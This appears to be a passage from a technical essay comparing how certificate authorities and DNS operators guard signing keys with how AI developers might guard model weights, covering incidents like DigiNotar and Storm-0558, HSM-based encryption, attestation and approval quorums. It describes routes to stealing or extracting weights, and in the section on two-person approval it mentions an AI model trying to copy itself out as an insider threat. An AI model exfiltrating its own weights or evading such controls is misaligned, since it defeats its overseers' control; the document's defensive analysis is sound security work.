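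IANA published the new key in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Many resolvers can accept a new key automatically, but only after detecting it there for 30 days. The switch came on 11 October 2026, 21 months after publication. By then, according to ICANN, more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their status had accepted the new key. That figure excludes resolvers that send no reports, some of which may be old and poorly maintained.

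The switch went largely to plan. ICANN said on 15 October that the change was complete and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to the Japanese domain registry JPRS (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). The German newsletter Domain Brief found a few individual reports of problems (*Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*). One administrator described mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu Linux that could no longer look up signed domains, so email got stuck. An ASUS user said their router's firmware contained only the old key.

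IANA is due to revoke the old KSK on 11 January 2027 and plans to start deleting it from its HSMs in April. This planned replacement, with no known theft, will have taken about three years from generating the new key to deleting the old one. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers the compromise or loss of the key, but IANA has never had to replace a KSK in an emergency.

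### DigiNotar kept its keys in HSMs and lost control of them

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to create fraudulent certificates for Google and many other organisations. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated and published interim findings that September and a full report, *Black Tulip*, in 2012.

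The intruder entered through DigiNotar's public web servers in June and worked through the internal network to the servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar kept these in a physically well-protected room, but staff could reach them over the network from their offices. The servers all belonged to the same Windows domain, so one administrator's password, which Fox-IT found to be weak, gave access to every one of them.

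The private keys were in network-connected HSMs, and Fox-IT did not report that the intruder had copied any of them. He didn't need copies because he could write scripts for the certificate software and have the HSMs sign his requests. Staff had to activate a key with a smartcard before the HSM would sign with it, but some keys were evidently active when the intruder arrived. Fox-IT noted that servers were producing revocation lists automatically, which required an active key. It eventually counted 531 fraudulent certificates.

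One fraudulent certificate was valid for every address under google.com. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, but it missed this one and told neither the public nor the browser makers. In August someone used the certificate to impersonate Google to users in Iran. Fox-IT found about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all Iranian, in DigiNotar's records of browsers checking the certificate. The deception came to light only because Google's browser, which had a list of the keys to expect from Google, warned an Iranian user.

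In a well-run hierarchy, DigiNotar could have revoked the subordinate authority that signed the Google certificate and kept its root. But the intruder had administrator access to all eight servers that managed its certificate authorities, including those for its roots. He had also tampered with the logs, which were stored on the same servers. Fox-IT found serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Without a complete list of what the intruder had signed, nobody could tell which keys were still safe to trust.

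Browser makers therefore removed DigiNotar's roots. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, cited DigiNotar's silence, the unknown extent of the breach, and the use of the certificates in real attacks. The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's operations, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

Another authority, Comodo, had survived a smaller incident in March 2011. An intruder took over a reseller's account and obtained nine fraudulent certificates. Comodo knew which ones they were, revoked them quickly and told the browser makers. The cases differ in scale, so they don't isolate the effect of disclosure, but they suggest that an authority can recover from signing fraudulent certificates if it can identify them.

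DigiNotar's hardware protected its keys from copying, as intended. But DigiNotar lacked real isolation of the root, human approval for each use of a valuable key, and records that an intruder on the same network couldn't alter. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the Forum adopted the first version of the industry's common minimum rules in November 2011, two months after DigiNotar's bankruptcy, and it took effect the following July.

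### Storm-0558 used a key that should have been retired

When someone logs in to a Microsoft online service, a Microsoft server signs a token, a short message that identifies the user. Outlook and other services accept the token if its signature verifies against one of Microsoft's published public keys. Someone with the matching private key can therefore make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

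In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and links to China, began reading email with forged tokens. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, reported in 2024 that the intrusion had affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. Microsoft learned of the intrusion in June, when the State Department noticed unusual activity in its own mail logs.

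The hackers had a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, but stopped after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic system to take over and no alert for old keys that were still valid. A separate software flaw then caused Microsoft's business email service to accept tokens signed with the consumer key, which let the hackers open government mailboxes.

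Microsoft has not established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it suggested that a crash had copied the key from a signing system's memory into a file, and that the hackers later found this file on the company's ordinary network. In March 2024 it conceded that it had not found a file containing the key. The Board called the intrusion preventable and criticised Microsoft for leaving the original explanation uncorrected for months.

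An HSM that blocked export of the key might have prevented the theft and limited the hackers to forging tokens only while they had access to Microsoft's systems. But nobody knows how they took the key, so an HSM might not have stopped them.

The case for regular replacement is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how the theft happened. A service that no longer accepts a key will reject every token signed with it, whoever has a copy. If Microsoft had retired the key in 2021 as planned, the copy would have been useless in 2023. Microsoft blocked the key within weeks of identifying it, which ended the forgeries but could not recover the emails already stolen.

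By September 2024, Microsoft was generating and storing token-signing keys for consumer and business accounts in HSMs and replacing them automatically, according to a progress report on its Secure Future Initiative. An intruder could still take over the program that requests the signatures, a risk DigiNotar also faced. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it had moved its consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory is shielded from the host computer and its administrators, and was moving the business service too. By November, most of the business service's signing machines had moved.

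## How size, constant use and irreversible theft set weights apart from keys

Certificate authorities use subordinate keys for daily work and revocation to recover from theft. AI developers have no equivalent of either for model weights. The table compares the three secrets. Its last column describes a frontier model that answers customers around the clock.

| | Root key | Subordinate key | Model weights |
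|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 bytes (P-256) | 32 bytes (P-256) | About 1 TB or more |
| Frequency of use | A few sessions a year | Up to thousands of signatures a second | Up to millions of tokens a second across a large service |
| Live copies | None between ceremonies | One or a few, in online HSMs | Many, each spread over several accelerators |
| Operations needed | Generate, sign, back up, erase | The same | Inference, training, fine-tuning, research on the model's internals, copying |
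| Can a deputy stand in? | Yes, any key it certifies | Yes, another subordinate | No, except for easier tasks |
| Can the owner end a thief's use? | Only with the help of browser makers | Yes, by revocation | No |
| What outputs reveal about the secret | Nothing useful | Nothing useful | Something, with no proven limit |

### One copy fills several chips

A private key on the P-256 curve takes up 32 bytes, and even a large RSA key fits in a few thousand. The weights of frontier models run to terabytes, according to RAND. Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, but open models give a rough indication. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 at 1.6 trillion parameters, which here means weights. These take up 1.6 TB at one byte each, or 800 GB at half a byte, a precision at which RAND says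 models still perform decently. At a round 1 TB, the weights are about 30 billion times the size of the P-256 key.

Disk space is cheap, so storing a terabyte is easy. Running the model is harder because the weights have to be in fast memory next to the processor. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has 80 GB of HBM, so a 1 TB model needs at least 13 H100s.

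Newer chips hold more. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, list eight memory stacks for Nvidia's new Rubin chip and a maximum of 64 gibibytes per stack for that type of memory. At that maximum, two chips could hold 1 TB. With the 48 GB stacks that the paper uses to compare memory types, it would take three. These are minimums, since the chips also need memory for the intermediate results of each conversation. In the same comparison, a 48 GB stack draws about 40 watts, more than a whole nShield card. The 21 stacks needed for 1 TB would draw about 840 watts, not counting the processors.

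A key fits inside a single chip, so there is no wiring between chips for an intruder to tap. Cerebras and Groq tried something similar with AI models, for speed rather than security, by putting large amounts of memory on the processor. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew this memory, and that both companies had to add external memory.

High-bandwidth flash, a proposed technology, might make a copy of the weights more compact again. One stack would hold about 512 GB, so two would be enough for 1 TB. Flash wears out with repeated rewriting, but weights don't change during inference. The security drawback is that flash keeps its contents when the power goes off, so a sealed device would have to encrypt the weights or actively erase them when someone broke in.

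Operators often run a model on far more chips than they need to hold one copy of its weights, because more chips can read the weights in parallel. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) calculated that GPT-3, a 2020 model whose weights would fit on five H100s, would answer fastest on 42. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a DeepSeek model running on 96 H100s in 12 servers.

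When a model runs across many chips, each chip may hold only a fraction of the weights. Splitting the weights this way protects them much less than secret sharing protects IANA's wrapping key. Four of IANA's volunteers could combine their shares and still learn nothing about the key, but a thief who copies one chip's memory has a usable part of the weights. Anyone who controls the software that coordinates the chips can probably access all the parts.

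### Every token needs another pass through the weights

A language model answers in two phases. During prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so they can use each weight they fetch many times. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time and go through all the layers again for each token. A processor can hold only a small part of the weights at once, so it fetches the rest from HBM as needed. *ThAME* (2026), a design for a new accelerator, explains that this traffic uses up the memory's bandwidth while the arithmetic units sit idle.

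Erdil gives a formula for the simplest case, a "dense" model (one that uses all its weights for every token) on a single chip. Suppose the model has *N* weights of *p* bytes each, the memory delivers *B* bytes a second, the processor performs *C* operations a second, and the chip serves *b* users at once. Producing one token for each user then takes

max(*pN*/*B*, 2*Nb*/*C*) seconds.

The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic, which is one multiplication and one addition per weight for each user. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 GB of memory, so a dense model that filled the memory could generate at most about 40 tokens a second for each user.

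Serving many users at once, known as batching, lets them share each read of the weights. With 100 users, a single read of 80 GB produces 100 tokens, or 0.8 GB per token, as long as the chip can do the arithmetic fast enough. But the chip still reads the whole 80 GB about 40 times a second.

Many recent models read fewer of their weights for each token because they use a design called mixture of experts. Their layers contain separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) gives figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, whose weights take up 134 GB at roughly half a byte each. Each token uses about 22 billion of the 235 billion weights, which means reading about 12 GB.

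An operator might then try to keep the weights in a secure store and fetch only the experts that each token needs. *Cacheable by Design?* tested a similar arrangement, though its purpose was to run a large model on a small machine. With the experts on a solid-state drive, the model ran at 0.44 tokens a second. A usable speed of 10 tokens a second would have required reading 120 GB a second from the drive, far more than it could deliver.

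A busy service also loses much of the saving, because different users' tokens need different experts. If the router uses one expert in *s* and chooses at random, Erdil calculates that a batch of *b* tokens needs on average a share

1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b*

of all the experts. With one expert in 32, a single token needs 3 percent of them, a batch of 16 needs 40 percent, and a batch of 100 needs 96 percent.

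Operators can reduce these figures. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) routed tokens to experts that other tokens in the batch already needed. With batches of 16, this cut the delay in the expert layers by 39 percent in one Qwen model and 15 percent in a larger one, with no significant loss of accuracy. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) recommends spreading the experts over many accelerators and batching enough requests to keep each expert about as busy as a dense layer. Both methods make generating tokens more efficient, but neither lets the operator keep any expert offline, since the next token may need it within milliseconds.

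Measured by number of operations, an HSM can be as busy as hardware running a language model. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service produced 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours, or about 1.9 million a second. About 90 of the fastest nShield cards could together produce signatures at that rate. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, reported about 2,200 tokens a second from each Nvidia H200 chip running a DeepSeek model, which is about a tenth of the rate at which one of those cards can produce signatures.

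The larger difference is how much of the secret each operation uses. If the card reread its 32-byte key for every signature, it would read about 700 kilobytes a second. An H100 can read more than 3 terabytes a second, nearly five million times as much.

Signing with a root key can also be done in advance. IANA signs enough key sets in one afternoon to cover three months, but a model can only answer a question after someone asks it. DeepSeek reused stored intermediate results for 56 percent of the 608 billion input tokens it processed that day. This saves computation when a prompt repeats earlier text, but the chips still need the weights to generate the new answer.

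Operators therefore load the weights when the service starts and leave them in memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that these copies often sit in other companies' data centres. The chips hold them unencrypted, because decrypting the weights on every pass would slow the model too much. Developers may have further copies for training and research. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, a leader of the task force behind the draft SL5 standard, mentioned that some researchers still had weights on their laptops.

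### Researchers need more than a signing command

An HSM makes a key by drawing a random number, and never has to change it. Developers make weights by training, which for a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators. At each step, the chips run the model on some examples, calculate how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and adjust the weights accordingly. They have to read and overwrite the weights repeatedly and exchange large amounts of data about them. RAND allowed for the possibility that a sealed device could not support training, in which case the developer would train the model on a completely isolated network and load the finished weights into the devices there.

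The work does not end when training does. Researchers fine-tune the model, look for the causes of faults, and do interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs. For much of this they need to see the values that pass between layers, and it is hard to show these without giving away the weights. Take a layer that multiplies an input vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W*:

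*y* = *Wx*.

A researcher who can choose *x* and see *y* can set the first entry of *x* to 1 and the others to 0. The output is then the first column of *W*. Repeating this for each entry gives the whole matrix, so a layer with 10,000 inputs takes 10,000 queries. Nobody knows a comparable way to recover the private key from a sound signature scheme.

A customer who sees only the model's answers would find it much harder to work out the weights, because the layers in between obscure how each weight affects the answer. Even so, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper cited by RAND, describes how Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of some commercial models through ordinary queries. Customers can also train an imitation of the model on its answers, a method known as distillation.

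Commands for researchers need careful design for the same reason. RAND warns against a command that returns a single weight by its position, since an insider could call it repeatedly until they had every weight. A less obvious risk is letting researchers supply their own loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. An insider could define the loss as the value of a particular weight, and the system would report that value.

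For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two fixed commands instead. The first takes inputs to the model's first layer and returns the last layer's outputs. The second works backwards: it takes the rate at which the error changes with each output and returns the rate at which the error changes with each input. These commands suit some research, but popular debugging and interpretability tools give users full access to the weights, and adapting those tools would take a lot of work.

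RAND's experts could not agree on how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number is very small, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart argued that the strict compartments typical of secret US government programmes would reduce productivity too much at AI companies. A certificate authority hardly faces this problem, because its staff don't need to study the root key to develop the next one. RAND thinks restricted commands can ease the conflict between security and productivity by letting many employees work with a model without being able to copy it.

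### No certificate can make another file do the same job

A subordinate key is mathematically unrelated to the root key that certifies it and produces different signatures. The root key gives its owner a kind of authority, which the owner can pass on to any other key by signing a short file.

Weights are valuable for what they compute. A developer could sign a certificate authorizing a small model to answer on behalf of a large one, and customers' software could check the signature, but this would not improve the small model's answers. A file that could replace the large model would have to answer the same questions equally well, and a thief would then want it as much as the original.

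Developers can compress a model by reducing the number of bits per weight, which makes it cheaper to run, and the compressed version can replace the original in many uses. But RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would be satisfied with a 4-bit copy, so the compressed version needs nearly the same protection as the original.

Weaker models can take over easier tasks, so fewer machines need the best weights, but they can't do the tasks for which customers pay for the best model. Developers can also issue passwords and access tokens to customers and cancel them, much as a certificate authority issues and revokes certificates. These credentials control who may use the model, but a copy of the original weights still has to be in memory to answer customers' requests.

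### Stolen weights keep working

A stolen signing key is useful only while other people's software accepts its signatures, so Storm-0558's forged tokens stopped working once Microsoft blocked the key. A thief with the weights, suitable chips and a program to run the model doesn't need anyone else's software to accept them, so the developer cannot disable the stolen copy. Thiergart adds that anyone with the weights can remove the safety training the developer added before release.

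The theft of some keys is also irreversible. If a thief has both an encrypted file and the key that decrypts it, the owner can change the key for future files but can't make the stolen file unreadable. Certificate authorities are fortunate to guard signing keys, which are useful only as long as others accept them.

Misuse of stolen weights is also harder to notice, because whoever has them can run them in private for years. By contrast, someone with a fraudulent certificate has to present it to a victim's browser, which is how the false Google certificate from DigiNotar came to light.

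The best-known example of an owner losing control of its weights involved LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta released in 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered the models on 24 February to researchers who asked for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. The largest had 65 billion parameters, and LLaMA outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case.

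About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent download link on the forum 4chan. People downloading a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. By 4 March, a user quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact* was running the smallest model in about 22 GB of GPU memory, which a top gaming card can provide. Someone also used Meta's page on the code-hosting site GitHub to ask the company to add the unauthorised link.

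Users also put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Meta sent takedown requests. Vice quoted a GitHub notice that called one copy an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", and that copy went offline. But a takedown request works only if the host can be identified and is willing to comply, and it could not remove the files from the computers of people who had already downloaded them. According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

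The leak shows how little an owner can do once copies are circulating. It is not evidence of how well an HSM or any other barrier would have worked, because Meta had given complete copies to outsiders and relied on them to follow the licence. A frontier model would probably spread less widely today, since running it takes several data-centre chips rather than one gaming card. The hardware requirement would not stop a state, which could buy or rent the chips and would have good reason to keep the copy to itself.

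Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, and even the largest LLaMA is now far behind the frontier. But the developer can't speed this up by revoking the weights, and the thief can use the model's full capabilities in the meantime.

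## Encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module

A developer can't revoke stolen weights, but it can encrypt them so that most copies are useless to a thief. It then has to guard a 32-byte key, which fits in an ordinary HSM. This is the most direct way to use certificate authorities' equipment to protect weights, but the protection lasts only until a machine loads the model.

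### Two keys for one file

Operators normally use envelope encryption, which takes two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key in the HSM encrypts the data key. If *W* is the weight file, *D* the data key and *K* the wrapping key, the operator stores

Enc(*D*, *W*) and Enc(*K*, *D*).

The encrypted weights are as large as the model, and the encrypted copy of the data key *D* is at most a few hundred bytes. Decrypting the weights requires *D*, and recovering *D* from storage requires the HSM or one of its backups.

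The HSM processes only 32 bytes at a time, and ordinary processors handle the terabyte file. The operator can also replace the wrapping key with little computation, by having the HSM decrypt *D* with the old key and encrypt it with a new one. Someone who has already copied *D* can still decrypt the file after this change. To prevent that, the operator has to encrypt the whole file again with a new data key and delete the old copies.

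AES-GCM, a common encryption method that also detects tampering, can encrypt at most about 69 GB as a single message, so a 1 TB weight file must be split into at least 15 pieces. Each piece needs its own starting number, because if two pieces share one, an attacker can combine the encrypted pieces to cancel out the encryption and learn how the originals differ.

### One model load, from storage to accelerator

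Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for loading encrypted weights. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, now called Irregular, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. Anthropic gave the security of its weights as one of two main reasons to adopt such a system.

The design relies on confidential computing, in which hardware prevents the server's operating system and administrators from reading an isolated area of memory, and on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it has loaded. A key service screens requests before they reach the HSM. The table follows one copy of the weights and shows where an intruder could find unencrypted data.

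| Step | Readable weights | Readable data key |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The server fetches the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key from storage. | None | None |
| 2. The server starts a loader program in an isolated area. The loader creates a temporary key pair, and the hardware signs an attestation covering the program and the temporary public key. | None | None |
| 3. The loader sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the key service, which checks the signature and looks for the program on its approved list. | None | None |
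| 4. The HSM decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the temporary public key. | None | In the HSM |
| 5. The loader recovers the data key and decrypts the weights. | In isolated processor memory | In isolated processor memory |
| 6. The loader sends the weights to the accelerators through an encrypted channel. | In isolated processor memory and accelerator memory | In isolated processor memory |
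| 7. The model answers users. | In accelerator memory | None, if the loader has deleted it |

The signed attestation has to include the temporary public key. Otherwise an intruder on the server could forward a genuine attestation with their own public key attached, and the HSM would encrypt the data key for the intruder. Including the public key makes a stolen attestation useless to anyone who lacks the matching private key.

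Some accelerators could attest to the key service themselves. The server's main processor would then only pass along encrypted data, and the weights would first be decrypted inside the accelerator.

The table starts with an encrypted file, but training usually produces an unencrypted one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted file is ready, or training inside an isolated area as well. They also warn that an insecure backup of the weights may defeat all of these protections.

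### Who controls the approved list

Microsoft sells a version of this called Secure Key Release. According to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, the product releases an HSM-protected key only to an environment that passes a check by Microsoft's own attestation service. The customer writes a policy listing the facts the attestation must contain.

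In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the wrapping key stays in the HSM and the machine receives a single data key. The service instead releases the customer's key from the HSM, encrypted for the machine that requested it, and customers must mark the key as exportable when they create it. A developer who used that key as a wrapping key would let the machine decrypt every data key encrypted under it. Using a separate wrapping key for each model would limit the machine to that model's data keys.

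The sample policy in Microsoft's guide for confidential virtual machines checks that the machine has a genuine AMD processor with memory isolation and meets Microsoft's standard for such machines. It doesn't identify the program running on the machine. The guide separately limits the release permission to one machine's login, but software on that machine could still request the key and misuse it. A policy for model weights would need to be much more specific. One example in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* checks who signed the isolated program. The attestation token is also valid for eight hours, so the HSM may release the key based on evidence several hours old.

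A strict policy helps only if an intruder can't change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of someone who takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud provider. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, adds themselves to the key's policy and asks the service to decrypt, all without breaching the HSM's casing or firmware. An intruder can also exploit old entries on the list. If the developer retires a loader because of a security flaw but forgets to remove it from the list, an intruder can start the old version, exploit the flaw and obtain the key.

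The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that stealing weights encrypted in this way would require breaking the same protections that secure users' queries. That seems right for outsiders but less so for insiders. A user's software can check the attestation before sending a query, so the developer can't quietly substitute another program, but the developer's own staff decide which programs receive the key to the weights.

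Where the key service runs affects who can get at the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but the provider can technically use the key, and so can anyone who takes over the developer's account.
- A service on the developer's own machine removes that risk. The developer then has to build it securely and check attestations correctly, which is difficult.
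- A service inside the isolated area with the model keeps the key from ever leaving that area, though the developer still has to build it.

RAND's SL4 benchmark requires the key that encrypts the weights to be generated in the isolated area and stored only there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret this as requiring the last arrangement. They consider releasing keys from a separate HSM sufficient for SL3 but not for SL4.

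For particularly risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights. This idea comes directly from the offline root key. It would suit a model that starts up once a week, but a public service that adds and restarts machines all day would need the key service connected most of the time.

### What encryption covers and what it leaves exposed

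If the keys are stored elsewhere, someone who steals a disk, a backup or a discarded server gets only encrypted data. Encryption also protects weights in transit. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues relies on this. It limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave, an isolated network segment containing every system with direct access to the weights, so anything too large for the limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media.

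Encryption also makes disposal easier. A developer can make any forgotten copies on old disks unreadable by erasing the wrapping key and its backups, as long as no one has kept the data key.

A thief might steal the encrypted file now and try to decrypt it later. Cryptographers expect 256-bit AES to withstand quantum computers, but they don't expect RSA to, and Microsoft's service uses RSA to protect the released key on its way to the machine. A thief who also recorded that exchange might be able to read the weights once a large quantum computer exists. The model would probably be long out of date by then, so this matters less for weights than for secrets like diplomatic cables.

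The data key's small size is a more immediate problem. Stealing a terabyte over a network takes time and may attract attention, but a 32-byte key can be sent in a single message. If a flaw in the loader leaks the key, an intruder who already has the encrypted file can decrypt the model without taking any more data from the protected machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say operators can protect the encrypted file less strictly than the isolated area, for example by keeping it in ordinary cloud storage. A developer worried about capable states would do better to guard the file closely as well.

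Microsoft is building HSMs into individual servers to protect keys while programs use them. That could make the data key harder to steal, but the decrypted weights would still have to go into memory.

Switching off the HSM prevents new copies of the weights from being loaded but doesn't affect those already running. Cohere's *Security Model* points out that, without confidential computing, the company that supplies the machines can read anything in their memory. A busy service has many such machines, so encryption protects idle copies most.

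### Who approves a new copy

Copying an encrypted file does little harm by itself. A usable copy appears when the HSM releases the data key and a machine decrypts the weights, so the HSM is a natural place to require approval.

RAND's SL2 benchmark allows untracked copies on the company's servers if each copy meets the security requirements. At SL3, the developer must keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed places. RAND requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy, even when the company is setting up a new data centre or duplicating a production model. The company must also record and monitor the copying. At least two people must approve any change to security-sensitive code, and RAND stresses that there must be no way to bypass this, such as a command that forces a change through.

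An AI company can't gather a quorum every time one of its thousands of machines restarts. RAND's rule allows for this by letting a single approval cover a fixed number of copies. A quorum might sign an authorisation that names the program, the site, the number of loads and an expiry date. The HSM could then enforce it automatically, much as one DNS ceremony covers three months of signing. The policy language in Microsoft's guide can't express such a limit, since it only tests whether a fact equals a given value, so the developer would need its own code in the HSM. Cancelling the authorisation would prevent further loads but would not remove the weights from machines that had already loaded them.

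Developers have for some years endorsed requiring approval from more than one person. Anthropic argued in 2023 that nobody should have permanent access to the systems most important for building and running frontier models. Employees would instead get temporary access after giving a colleague a business reason. In May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to the weights among more than 100 controls. It did not say whether a senior executive must approve each copy, as RAND recommends.

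Thiergart and colleagues (2026) call for two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to their draft, which notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. Requiring two people's approval would hinder such a model if it controlled only one employee's account.

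### How few people should have access

RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many people may have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may use an isolated network with direct access, and only 20 may make copies.

The main reason for these limits is that employees can be bribed, threatened or deceived. RAND's experts estimate that a typical crime syndicate or similar group has a 60 to 80 percent chance of bribing or persuading someone at an arbitrary target, and that the most capable states have a chance of more than 80 percent. RAND notes that recruiters for a foreign government can pose as anyone, including campaigners who share the employee's worries about AI.

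The table gives the chance that a group with copying rights contains enough corrupt people to make an illicit copy, for different group sizes and numbers of required approvers. It assumes that each person has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others.

| People with copying rights | One person can copy alone | Two people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
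| 100 | 63% | 26% |

The 1 percent is only an illustration, and real approvers who aren't corrupt may still approve a colleague's request without checking it. But requiring a second person makes the risk with 50 people lower than with 20 who can each act alone. This may explain part of the disagreement among RAND's experts over headcount, since someone who trusts the approval system has less reason to insist on a very short list.

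The experts also differed widely on how burdensome such measures would be. At SL4 and SL5, the most controversial measures were the ones likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Copying rights are probably the easiest to restrict, because few researchers need to create full copies. Limiting direct access to 50 people would affect far more daily work.

### The risk of losing the key for good

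RAND's SL5 benchmark adds an irrecoverable key policy, under which the company must have no alternative way to retrieve any key that protects the weights. If the key is lost, the data are "lost forever". The rule prevents an attacker from obtaining a key by posing as a locked-out employee or pressuring whoever runs the recovery system. Cloud services tend to favour recovery; the key in Microsoft's sample, for example, stays recoverable for 90 days.

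Losing the only key could mean losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Machines already running the model would still have the weights in memory, but a device built to RAND's SL5 design would have no command to output them.

Keeping the key service inside an isolated environment can increase the risk of losing the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some isolated environments have no permanent storage, so the service might have to run continuously and keep its keys in memory. A power failure that stopped every copy of the service would then destroy the keys.

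Splitting a key into shares reduces the risk of losing it without giving any one person the whole key. Suppose anyone holding a key or a share has a 5 percent chance of losing it. If any five of seven shares can rebuild the key, as with IANA's wrapping key, the company loses the key only when three or more shares are lost, which happens about 0.4 percent of the time. Requiring only three of seven makes loss far less likely, but an attacker then needs to corrupt only three people. These figures hold only if people lose their shares independently. A fire in a shared safe or a ban on travel could affect several holders at once, so they should keep their shares in different places.

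A backup HSM at a second site protects against a broken device or a destroyed building. It also gives attackers another place to break into, so it needs the same guards and the same quorum as the first. Shares and backups seem compatible with RAND's rule if no one can use them to bypass the normal approval process.

The developer could also encrypt the copies at two sites under unrelated keys. Losing one key would then make only one copy unreadable, but a thief could choose whichever site was easier to steal from.

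Whichever method the developer uses, it should test recovery before it destroys the unencrypted weights left over from training. Staff can restore the wrapping key on a second HSM, decrypt the file on an approved machine and check that the result matches the original. Until then, the unencrypted weights may be the only copy the developer can be sure of reading.

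## Running a model inside tamper-resistant hardware

Protecting the weights after a machine has decrypted them would require accelerators that work like an HSM, holding the weights, computing with them and releasing only the answers. Accelerators already on sale protect loaded weights from hostile software fairly well, with little loss of speed. They offer much less protection against someone who can open the server.

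### What the draft standard requires of an accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues describe in their draft SL5 standard what such an accelerator would need. They assume that an attacker may control the host, the ordinary server that sends data and commands to the accelerator. The table compares their main requirements with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Requirement | What it involves | Nvidia Blackwell |
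|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | A secret identity key in each chip, which lets the chip prove what it is and which firmware it started | Yes |
| Memory the host cannot read | The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and the host cannot override it | Partly, because it relies on a trusted processor in the host |
| Encrypted links | Accelerators encrypt everything they send to one another | Yes, among directly linked GPUs |
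| Signed code only | The accelerator checks a signature on every program, down to single operations | Partly, for the same reason as memory |
| Tamper protection | Covers every part that handles unencrypted data, including the compute cores and memory | No, because Nvidia excludes physical attacks |

The manufacturer puts an identity key into the chip, for example by burning tiny fuses. The chip signs its attestations with this key, so a developer can check the chip before sending it any weights. Accelerators that run a model together also have to check one another, because otherwise an intruder could connect a modified device to the group and receive part of the model.

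To keep the host from reading decrypted data, the accelerator must cut off the host's access to a memory region before it decrypts anything there, and it must finish encrypting the results before it restores access.

The signed-code rule gives weaker protection than RAND's proposed device, which would have no function for outputting weights. An accelerator that runs any signed program will also run one that copies the weights out, so the developer's code-signing key becomes nearly as sensitive as the weights. The key is much easier to protect than the weights, however. It is small, replaceable and needed only when the software changes, so it suits an HSM and a quorum. The developer has less control over the accelerator's firmware, because the chip accepts any update signed by the manufacturer. A state that obtained the manufacturer's signing key could write firmware that switches off the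 other protections.

Tamper protection is the requirement furthest from current practice. The draft leaves the choice of mechanism to each organisation and mentions erasing sensitive data as one possible response to tampering. It also requires protection during manufacturing, since someone who alters the chip's design could add a backdoor that bypasses the other protections.

The task force does not know whether accelerators that meet these requirements will be available in time. Because new hardware features take years to develop, the task force urges AI companies to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed.

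### Permitted operations that leak weights when combined

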